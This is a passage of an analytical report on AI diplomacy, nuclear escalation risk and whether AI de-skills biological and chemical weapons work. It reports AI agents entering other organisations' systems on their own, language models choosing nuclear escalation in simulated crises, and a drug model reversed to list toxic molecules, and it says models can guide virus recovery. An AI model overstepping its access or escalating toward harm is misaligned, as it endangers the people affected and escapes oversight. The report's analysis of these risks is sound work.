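Neither text defines an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked AFP whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the channel could help if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by themselves, as OpenAI's agents had got into other organisations' systems. In that case, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

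Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, visits and hotlines, help rivals understand each other's intentions. They count as arms control in the broad sense, but they do not limit what either side may build or use. The US-China channel is of this kind, and the announced texts contain no limit that an inspector could check. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would not restrict either side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that he saw almost no prospect of an AI arms control treaty any time soon.

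Confidence-building has prevented trouble before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In 1972 they went further and agreed on rules for incidents at sea, including which manoeuvres naval commanders should avoid and which signals they should use when ships came close. The US-China channel is more like the hotline, since nobody has announced rules of conduct for AI agents or for those who run them. A hotline also fails if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

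Talk of shared risks probably helped to create the dialogue. *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, in the Hong Kong business daily 信報財經新聞, reports that Bessent hoped to agree protocols on runaway agents and hostile non-state actors. Neither government wants these threats, and neither has to give up an advantage to discuss them. But the two countries were also trying to stabilise their trade relations, and AI was one item on a longer agenda. OpenAI's incidents provided a concrete reason for a hotline, whatever either government believed about superintelligence.

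Chan also points to Trump's confidence that America is ahead, which he says gives the president more room to approve such talks. If so, framing AI as a contest helped the diplomacy, contrary to what critics of race talk would expect. The talks would also be fragile, because a Chinese breakthrough could remove that confidence.

Trump used both framings in November. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and said that "we have to cherish it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the White House on 20 November, he announced "joint guardrails" with China, then added that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Someone who believes this can accept only guardrails that don't prevent a country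 from winning. US policy that week is consistent with this view. On 16 November, three days before the meeting with Xi, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which may count as the exchange promised for that month. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the officials' dialogue, but without a public account of the meeting, it is unclear whether the officials met that day.

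### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The understanding on human control goes further than the incident channel because it would restrict how armies use AI. Bessent described it in a CNBC interview on 20 November, but his wording varied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any" military decisions AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

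These are three different rules. Suppose a general orders an offensive and sends out 500 drones that each pick their own targets. This breaks the first rule, because the drones make military decisions without a human, but satisfies the third, because a human launched the operation. Whether it satisfies the second depends on what counts as a major action. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, raises much the same question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every strike.

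Under the third rule, states could keep the weapons that most worried the delegates meeting in Geneva that same week, because a person activates those weapons too. The United States could therefore consistently agree with Xi that humans must be involved and still oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Like "meaningful human control" in the treaty debate, the promise is easy to accept because it is vague.

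VOA also reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but mentioned no limits on military systems. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is still broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

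Even a vague promise can have some effect, because an American or Chinese officer who objects to handing a decision to a machine can now cite a president. But both armies have reasons to interpret the promise loosely. According to Frudd, Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Human checks take time, so an army that wants AI for speed will be tempted to shorten them.

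Liao thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone specifies which decisions must stay with people. He also says there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Negotiators would need such scenarios to define an incident or to decide at which point in an attack a human must give approval.

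## Do stories of machines starting a nuclear war distort estimates of nuclear risk?

When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, they were responding to one of the oldest fears about AI. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published simulations in which language models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and concluded that "AI likes nukes (for now)". The figure comes from Payne's paper, but it describes how three models played one particular game, which leaves out most of what determines the risk of nuclear war.

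### What the models did

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The games involved two fictional states resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one ahead in nuclear weapons and the other in troops. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

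The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over rare minerals, a standoff like the one over Berlin, a plot to overthrow the government and a feared nuclear first strike. Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side holding more territory won.

The models chose among 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a value, which the models could not see. Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration has a value of 125, a tactical strike on a military target 450, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. He counted a game as involving tactical nuclear use if it reached 450 or more, and 20 of the 21 games did. Three reached all-out war. Two of the options above 450 are threats against cities,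 so a model could meet this threshold without firing anything.

King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), further blurs the distinction between nuclear threats and strikes. Its headline gives 95% as the share of crises with nuclear signalling, but it later quotes Payne giving the same figure for tactical nuclear use. The paper reports 95% for both.

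A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose options at or above 450 at most 11% of the time. This is compatible with nuclear use in 95% of games, because the games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two players. If every choice had an independent 10% chance of being nuclear, the share of games with at least one nuclear choice would be 1 − 0.9^31, or about 96%. Counting games this way is reasonable, since a single nuclear strike in a real crisis would be a catastrophe, but it makes the result depend partly on how long the games last.

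### How the rules favoured escalation

Each turn, the side that had chosen the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities earned little territory until someone had crossed the tactical threshold, so a state that wanted its threats to count had a reason to cross it. The published rules subtract losses from each side's forces but do not count dead civilians. The models could not see the values, but they could see the results of earlier turns.

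Accidents also made actions more severe, never milder. Whenever a model chose an option at 125 or above, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. The LessWrong critique counts 46 accidents in the 21 games, and two of the three all-out wars began when the program replaced GPT-5.2's choice, which was a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

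Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. It did so in the first-strike scenario, where the models were told that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. Claude began the same scenario cautiously, citing only moderately reliable intelligence about the enemy.

Some results are harder to attribute to the game's rules. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The only game in which neither side crossed it was one that GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns. A model that looks restrained in one test may therefore behave very differently in another, although Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, which also differed. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action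 any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which the models did 45 times, or in about 7% of cases.

At least one simplification in the coverage made the models look better. Axios reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear use, and *Shall we play a game?* (Payne 2026), a summary for general readers, gives the same figure. In the paper, 25% covers all nuclear-level actions, including threats. After tactical use, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another.

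### What the games can say about real crises

The study had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, and Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. It also had no human players, so it cannot support the claim in a New York Post headline that models are more willing than people to start a nuclear war. Max Lamparth and colleagues provided better evidence for that comparison in 2024, when they put language models and national security experts through the same simulated US-China crisis. By Payne's account of their results, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

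Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about language models, whereas analysts hold wargames to study human judgement under pressure. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer people have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they keep their doubts private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn the exaggerated position without the doubts.

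This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts. Panda and Reddie also misread Payne when they write that he blames escalation on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that human raters prefer. Payne suggests that this training made GPT-5.2 more restrained, and that deadlines overcame the restraint.

Other simulations have produced different results. Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, describes running a language model hundreds of times through a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. He gave it military doctrine and historical cases, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use usually came when one side was about to lose a conventional campaign, and it was usually limited. Most wars ended in stalemate or bargaining. Keay's article gives no percentages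 to compare with Payne's. Together, the two projects suggest that how much a model escalates depends heavily on what its designer tells it and rewards it for.

Payne is concerned about models that advise people, and he told Axios that militaries already use them this way. He does not claim that anyone is about to let a chatbot launch missiles. Axios also reports that the US military used Claude during the January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro. When a model advises people, it is useful to know that a deadline can change its behaviour, whether or not it resembles a human leader.

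### Singer's and Johnson's objections

Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, thinks the image of an AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more likely dangers. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he traces the image to a 1957 film, *The Invisible Boy*, and argues that it has influenced research grants, legislation and summits. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited AI in nuclear decision-making among its reasons for moving its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

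James Johnson, who wrote *AI and the Bomb* (2023), had argued earlier that film and fiction set expectations on both sides. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) cites his observation that AI's effect on deterrence depends less on its technical capacity than on how people perceive its purpose. A government that imagines its rival's AI controls nuclear launches may misread a much more mundane system, such as one that schedules repairs to missile silos. Someone who finds the films silly can make the opposite mistake and dismiss every connection between AI and nuclear war.

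Singer doubts the film version mainly because leaders do not hand over the most important decision of their lives, and autocrats are the least likely to do so. China gives launch authority to one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission. Armies also have little use for AI in choosing nuclear targets, which are mostly large and chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. There has also never been a nuclear war that could provide training data.

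This is strong evidence against plans to hand the launch decision to machines, but it is not conclusive, because secret nuclear projects might not appear in published procurement requests. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to a few duty officers if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. Soviet leaders who feared dying before they could retaliate agreed to automate part of the process, but they kept people in it.

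Singer is less convincing when he says that leaders would not follow AI advice against their own judgement. A president who never uses a chatbot may still receive a briefing that officers wrote with one, and that briefing may have shaped his judgement. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command and control to process information faster.

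The risk of a machine starting a nuclear war depends heavily on how likely people are to delegate the decision to it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year of a serious nuclear crisis, a 0.1% chance that a machine makes the decision in that crisis, and a 95% chance that the machine chooses nuclear use. The yearly risk is then 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.95, or about 1 in 53,000. If people decide instead, and bad information or haste caused by AI raises their chance of using nuclear weapons in such a crisis from 1% to 1.25%, the added yearly risk is 0.02 × 0.0025, or 1 in 20,000.

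On these figures, the less dramatic danger is more than twice as large as the risk of a machine launch. If the chance of delegation were 1% instead of 0.1%, a machine launch would be the larger danger, at about 1 in 5,300. The 95% figure matters much less than the chance of delegation, which Payne's games were not designed to measure. An analyst who uses the 95% in an estimate without accounting for delegation will overstate the risk from machine launches. The other risk remains even if nobody delegates a launch, so an analyst who dismisses AI on those grounds will leave it out.

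### Faulty warning

There is good evidence that warning systems fail. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Zatsepina notes that governments keep some close calls secret.

Predictions about whether AI would make false alarms more or less common are conjecture. Some researchers expect it to detect threats more reliably. Others point out that designers have few real cases to train it on and may not know what the training data lacks. Even a large improvement could leave most alarms false. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days and a real attack happens once in 100,000. About 1 alarm in 100 is then real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about 1 in 11 is real, so an officer who believes an alarm will still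 usually be wrong. But false alarms would come about 27 years apart, and many officers would serve a whole career without seeing one.

A system can also work as intended and still contribute to a war. Zatsepina calls this inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a deliberate step without realising how threatening it looks to the other. She argues that AI could make this more likely between Russia and the West, because they mean different things by deterrence. Russian strategists put more weight on coercive signals and early escalation, and software built on Western assumptions might misread these moves. She bases her argument on doctrine and official statements, and does not claim to know how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces.

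False information can also reach leaders from outside the warning system. According to Singer, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online. Their reactions show that such images can deceive people in charge of nuclear weapons, but not that a fake could get past the checks that should come before a launch.

### Less time to decide

Singer puts the traditional time for verifying an incoming strike and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. He expects boost-glide weapons, which manoeuvre on the way to their target, to cut this to less than ten minutes because they get much closer before defenders detect them. AI helps to steer these weapons, but the shorter warning comes mainly from how they fly, so limits on AI in command systems would not restore the lost minutes. Satellites that detect the heat of a launch could still give some warning, though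 they might not show where the weapon was going.

People often decide badly under stress. During the Cuban missile crisis, US officials considered some of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. AI's overall effect on how much time leaders have to decide is less well understood. It could give them more time by analysing sensor data faster, or it could lead them to believe that they must act as fast as their rival's machines. Payne's deadline games provide little evidence on this, because the deadlines were numbers of turns and language models do not panic as a deadline approaches.

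### Undue trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Like Kitsch Liao, Kimball thinks it could affect people under pressure, and he adds that AI systems can sound confident when they are wrong. He also worries that commanders will receive a list of options written by an algorithm. A commander who rejects the option the algorithm recommends may still choose another from the same list.

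Payne's results are most relevant here, because a leader whose AI adviser never proposes a concession, even when their side is losing, may not consider one. But Payne tested models as leaders in a game that rewarded escalation, so his study doesn't show whether the same models would leave concessions out of a briefing for a human.

Singer notes that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". That makes blind trust less likely, but survey answers are a poor guide to what an officer will do with eight minutes left to decide and a system that has been right for years. Petrov distrusted his warning system, but one case cannot show how often other officers would do the same.

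### Fear that AI can find hidden forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on some weapons surviving an attack, so states hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. If a government believed its rival's AI could find all of its missiles, it might build more, put them on higher alert or strike before it lost them. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018), warned, "New AI capabilities might make people think they're going to lose if they hesitate."

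In Geist's argument, the danger comes from what people believe about the AI, so it can arise even if the AI doesn't work. A disarming strike is technically very hard, since an attacker who destroyed 95 of 100 mobile launchers would still face five nuclear missiles. China has long deterred the United States with far fewer warheads, now about 600 against 3,700 by Singer's count.

AI helps armies hunt mobile weapons. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to Singer, US drones found and destroyed hidden missiles and drones when Iranian forces tried to fire them. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and missiles on land are easier to find than submarines. Whether AI could expose a major power's whole arsenal remains conjecture. A government's fear of such exposure may depend on what its rivals boast about, so a defence official who claims that AI can see everything could add to the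 danger even if the country's sensors have not improved.

Conventional attacks on nuclear sites could have a similar effect. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but a government might if it thought such an attack was the start of an attempt to disarm it.

### The human-control pledge

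At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for keeping a human in the loop. Singer regards such measures as symbolic. He thinks the two leaders agreed easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide.

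In all four of the less dramatic routes, a human makes the final decision. Biden and Xi's pledge would be satisfied even if a president received a false warning, saw three options chosen by software, and ordered a strike within five minutes. The pledge also leaves out AI-guided conventional attacks on nuclear forces. It is not a treaty, has no inspections, and covers only two of the nine nuclear-armed states.

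The United States, Britain and France had made a broader statement in 2022, promising human control over actions critical to informing decisions on nuclear use as well as to executing them. That wording extends to warning and advice. Russia and China have not joined the statement, and Kimball reports that the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice. They have not agreed on definitions either. For example, the LessWrong critique suggests that an AI system might one day hold a veto over human escalation. It is unclear whether "human control" would permit a machine that could only prevent a launch.

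A narrow rule can still be worth having. The two governments give up almost nothing today by making the promise, but delegation could look more attractive later if warning times shrink or leaders fear that a first strike will kill them. Opponents of delegation could then cite a president's promise, as with the Shenzhen understanding. Singer's point that neither leader wanted to delegate partly counts in the pledge's favour, since states are most likely to keep limits on things they do not want. But it also means that the pledge probably reduces today's risk very little.

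The vivid story also gave Washington and Beijing something to agree on when they agreed on little else about nuclear weapons. Automation bias and inadvertent escalation are harder to explain briefly and harder to put into a one-sentence pledge. If officials treat the pledge as a start, the fear behind it will have been useful, but if they think it has dealt with AI and nuclear risk, Singer's complaint will be justified. It is not yet clear which has happened, because Singer lists many funders of work on AI and nuclear war but does not show that work on hypersonic weapons or crisis communication lost money as a result.

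Kimball considers the human-control principle "necessary" but "insufficient". He wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal and preferably binding commitment to it, and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to abandon plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. Singer would limit hypersonic weapons first. Giving up prompt retaliation or limiting hypersonic weapons would give leaders more time to question a false warning, whether it came from an AI system or, as in 1983, from a satellite.

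## Why do analysts disagree about whether AI makes biological and chemical weapons easier to build?

Much of the equipment for making biological and chemical weapons has ordinary uses in medicine and industry, so a lack of know-how may be what stops a hostile group. AI systems are good at explaining things, but analysts disagree about how much of that know-how an explanation can convey. The debate about AI and nuclear war is mostly about decisions rather than skill, because building a nuclear weapon takes scarce material that software cannot supply.

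Analysts also disagree about whether AI differs from earlier technologies. They use the term "de-skilling" when a tool lets untrained people do work that used to require experts. Officials and scientists have been predicting something like it for biological weapons for about 40 years.

### A prediction that keeps returning

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, after his advisers found them unreliable and of little military value. In 1986, the Pentagon official Douglas Feith told Congress that this judgement was "now quite unsustainable" (Shulman, 1986, *Military Spending Spurs Interest In Research on Biological Weapons*). The Defense Department expected to spend $73.2 million on biological weapons research in 1987, up from $14.9 million when President Reagan took office. Feith objected to the old judgement because he thought genetic engineering could produce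 designer weapons as well as designer drugs. He was warning that states could make worse weapons, not that amateurs could make them at all.

Terrorists became the main worry in the 1990s. According to *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006), officials assumed by the end of the Clinton administration that terrorists with biological weapons were a huge threat to the United States, though informed people inside and outside the administration disagreed. In 2003, the CIA's *The Darker Bioweapons Future* reported a scientific panel's view that genomics had put biotechnology into "an explosive growth phase" and that some engineered agents could be worse than any known disease.

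Synthetic biology tries to make living things easier to engineer, and de-skilling, or reducing the expertise this takes, was first presented as a benefit. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) collected statements by the field's leaders and commentators, including Markus Schmidt, who wrote that a "de-skilling" agenda might "unleash the full potential of biotechnology". In 2009, the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described the same agenda as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge in bioengineering", and therefore on an important barrier to biological weapons. Both the hope and the fear assumed that de-skilling would work, as they do with AI.

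Synthetic biologists were in an awkward position, which *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* calls the "synthetic biology/engineering conundrum". They could reassure security officials by admitting that their experiments still took skills that were hard to acquire, but then their field would look less like engineering.

Gene editing with CRISPR, a tool for altering DNA at chosen points, prompted similar claims. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point stated that reading, writing, altering and sharing genetic code "is now easily done". Chatbots then raised the same concern. In 2023, the journal *Science* reported on an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which undergraduates asked chatbots how someone might obtain a dangerous virus and got plausible-looking answers within an hour (Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024). The exercise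 involved no laboratory work, but later that year Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and President Biden ordered a study of the danger.

### Vogel's two framings

Kathleen Vogel, a biochemist and social scientist, has long studied why analysts keep reaching such conclusions. In *Intelligent assessment* (2013), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she contrasts two accounts of biotechnology. In the "biotech revolution", scientific advances quickly change the technology and the threats it poses, while in the "biotech evolution", change is slower and depends on social, economic and organisational conditions as well as technical ones. She thinks US intelligence and policy officials rely on the revolution account, and that this weakens their assessments. She had already argued in *Framing biosecurity* (2008) that the dominant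 framing draws attention away from other factors that affect the threat.

The two stories lead analysts to study different things. For example, the price of synthetic DNA fell from about $10 per base pair (one letter of genetic code) in 2000 to less than $0.10, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). An analyst who believes in a revolution sees that many more people can now afford it. An analyst who studies laboratories wants to know how often experiments with the DNA fail and who works out why, so the two can disagree about the danger even when they agree on the price.

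Studying laboratory practice does not always produce a reassuring answer. According to NC State, Vogel doubted that terrorists could easily use published synthetic biology, but she also found significant gaps in what analysts know about everyday laboratory work. Such studies are also slow, and some of the best evidence that Jefferson and her colleagues cite comes from student teams observed between 2009 and 2011. Analysts who accept the revolution story notice change sooner but raise more false alarms.

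### What written instructions leave out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who studies weapons programmes, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026) that analysts overrate explicit knowledge and underrate tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or formulas, but they gain tacit knowledge by practice. A protocol records only part of what its writers know. They also design it for their own equipment, supplies and surroundings, so people elsewhere have to adapt it before it works.

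Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon designed at an institute in Russia and produced at a factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The factory received samples and extensive protocols, but its staff needed five years to succeed. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only after a team of the weapon's designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site then took three more years of experiments, and the finished weapon differed from the original. A Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

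Stepnogorsk is strong evidence that documents were not enough, because its staff had state support and did not have to hide from the police. It is weaker evidence about a group that would settle for something cruder than a Soviet military weapon. Lentzos and colleagues describe a range of possible weapons, from ricin sent by post to engineered pathogens, and the simplest ones take far less skill to make.

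Some analysts define tacit knowledge as tips that experts have not bothered to write down, which a good AI system could supply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers this definition far too narrow. Personal knowledge comes from years of practice, and some of it is unconscious, so an expert may not know which of their habits makes an experiment succeed. Communal knowledge belongs to a team, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up. Other knowledge is embedded in an organisation's culture and the way it divides up work, which can also prevent people from learning, and no individual has all of this knowledge. A covert programme usually starts with little of it, and secrecy makes it harder for members to learn from one another.

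Student competitions show the same thing on a small scale. Jefferson and colleagues cite a study of one undergraduate team in iGEM, an international synthetic biology contest. One student planned to do both computer modelling and laboratory work, but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics. Participants in a workshop held by Jefferson and her colleagues compared synthetic biology to aircraft manufacturing, where standard parts have not enabled the public to build airliners.

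Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI doesn't remove these obstacles. Its instructions can contain serious errors that a beginner cannot recognise. Even perfect instructions would not give a beginner the manual skill to follow them or the judgement to adapt them. Experts can make better use of AI's answers, but they still have to test them in a laboratory.

### Getting through every stage

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that most assessments concentrate on designing a harmful organism and neglect the other work needed to turn it into a weapon. Production, stabilisation, testing and dissemination require different skills from design. Contamination sometimes thwarted both the American and the Soviet programmes, and some promising agents failed at intermediate stages. A weapons programme must also coordinate all the stages, which is as much a problem of management as of science.

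Suppose a project has five stages and a group has a 30% chance of getting through each (the numbers are invented). Its chance of completing all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If AI raises the chance at the design stage to 90%, the total rises to about 0.73%, three times the original, but the group still fails more than 99 times in 100. If AI instead raises the chance at every stage to 60%, the total rises to 7.8%, 32 times the original. Testing only the design stage cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

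Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would therefore judge a new technology by its effect on the whole process of developing a weapon, and focus policy on disrupting that process. Export controls force a covert programme to buy equipment from scattered suppliers, and the pieces may not work together. She also wants on-site inspections added to the Biological Weapons Convention. The prospect of inspectors or police led people in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to halt work, move equipment or destroy material. She is wary of regulating AI before anyone has studied what working scientists can do with it, and she blames exaggerated threats for costly and ineffective biosecurity projects after 2001.

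### Why the barrier may be weaker than it looks

The most direct reply comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They break a technical project into "elements of success", such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that language models can describe these in words. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), their definition implies that knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it.

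Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, but he learned from the internet how to make explosives. His notes show that he chose between methods, worked around shortages and repeatedly figured out why something had gone wrong. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

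Breivik's case shows that a determined person can acquire considerable practical skill alone. It applies better to chemical weapons than to biological ones, because explosives do not mutate or die, and Lentzos and colleagues regard the unpredictability of living organisms as a central difficulty. It is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded. Breivik did not have a chatbot, so his case is evidence that the barrier was never very high for some people, but it provides little evidence of how much AI lowers it.

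Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They concluded that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, a test case that they think applies to other viruses. This is good evidence that the models could express a lot of relevant knowledge. But the evidence consists of dialogues, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that accurate guidance is not enough.

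Analysts disagree about whether an AI system is more like the protocols that Stepnogorsk received or the scientists who arrived later. Unlike a protocol, a chatbot can answer questions and suggest why an experiment failed. But it cannot notice a bad habit that the user never mentions, as a colleague at the next bench might. Lalitha Sundaram, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, suggests looking beyond chatbots that give lists of instructions to more interactive kinds of AI-assisted training. Even a perfect teacher, though, might not have saved Stepnogorsk more than about two of its five years, because the other three years of experiments came after the experts had arrived.

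Faster diagnosis of mistakes could still matter a great deal. In the invented example above, a group that can try each stage four times, with a 30% chance of success on each attempt, has a 76% chance of getting through a stage and a 25% chance of completing all five. Anything that reduces the time or supplies lost to each failure therefore helps a patient group. A real group may not get four attempts, though, because each failure uses up supplies and gives the police more time.

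Automation may spare people from learning some skills. A customer of a cloud laboratory designs an experiment on a computer, and machines elsewhere carry it out. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, worries that such services could let people do without hands-on expertise. The company's staff still have the tacit knowledge, but the customer doesn't need it. Protection then depends on how well the company checks its customers and their requests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models, cites automation and outsourcing as reasons why today's bottlenecks may not last. AI systems are also starting to operate specialised software themselves. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI agents and found that they could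 manage initial interactions with biological design tools, which could reduce the expertise that users need.

AI may help trained biologists more than beginners. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer, already has laboratory skills, and may lack only knowledge of a neighbouring specialty. There are far fewer experts than amateurs, but each starts much closer to being able to do harm. Brent and McKelvey criticise existing tests for overlooking how AI helps such people. A safety test that recruits only novices would miss this effect, as would a policy based on the assumption that the typical threat is an amateur.

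The long record of mistaken predictions doesn't settle the matter either. Genetic engineering, genomics, DNA synthesis, synthetic biology and CRISPR all raised fears of a wave of attacks that did not follow. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple statistical rule for such short records, gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 1 in 7, that the next technology will bring one. That estimate assumes AI resembles the other five, which is the point in dispute. People can also combine AI with the earlier technologies, for example by using it alongside cheap DNA they have bought.

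### Forty thousand molecules

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed how easily someone could misuse a drug-discovery model. The model normally avoided toxic molecules, but the researchers rewarded it for finding them. In less than six hours, it listed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic, including some it scored as more toxic than known chemical weapons.

The researchers predicted these molecules on a computer but did not make them, so the result could not show whether anyone could produce them or whether they would be as poisonous as predicted. Sundaram notes that the model did not address stability, and that plenty of well-known toxins already exist. A large number of candidates does not help an attacker much if the hard part is making and using even one of them.

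Later accounts made the result sound more like a weapon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) introduces it by saying that empirical studies "demonstrate AI enabled biorisks", although the experiment concerned chemicals. It also calls some of the molecules "more deadly than known chemical weapons" without mentioning that this was a prediction. Chaudhry's paper describes researchers using the model "to generate dangerous chemical agents", which a reader could easily take to mean physical substances. Neither account is grossly wrong, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* also reports the view that the language models of late 2024 did not meaningfully increase biological risk. But each account leaves out a qualification, and a reader who gets the story third-hand may believe that an AI system invented 40,000 chemical weapons.

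The experiment was still worth publishing because it showed that a small change can make a model built to avoid harmful molecules search for them instead, and that the search takes hours. This matters to governments that rely on lists of controlled chemicals, because a new molecule may not be on any list. The Chemical Weapons Convention is less vulnerable to this problem because it bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, whether a person or a computer designed them.

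### Why states have mostly stayed away

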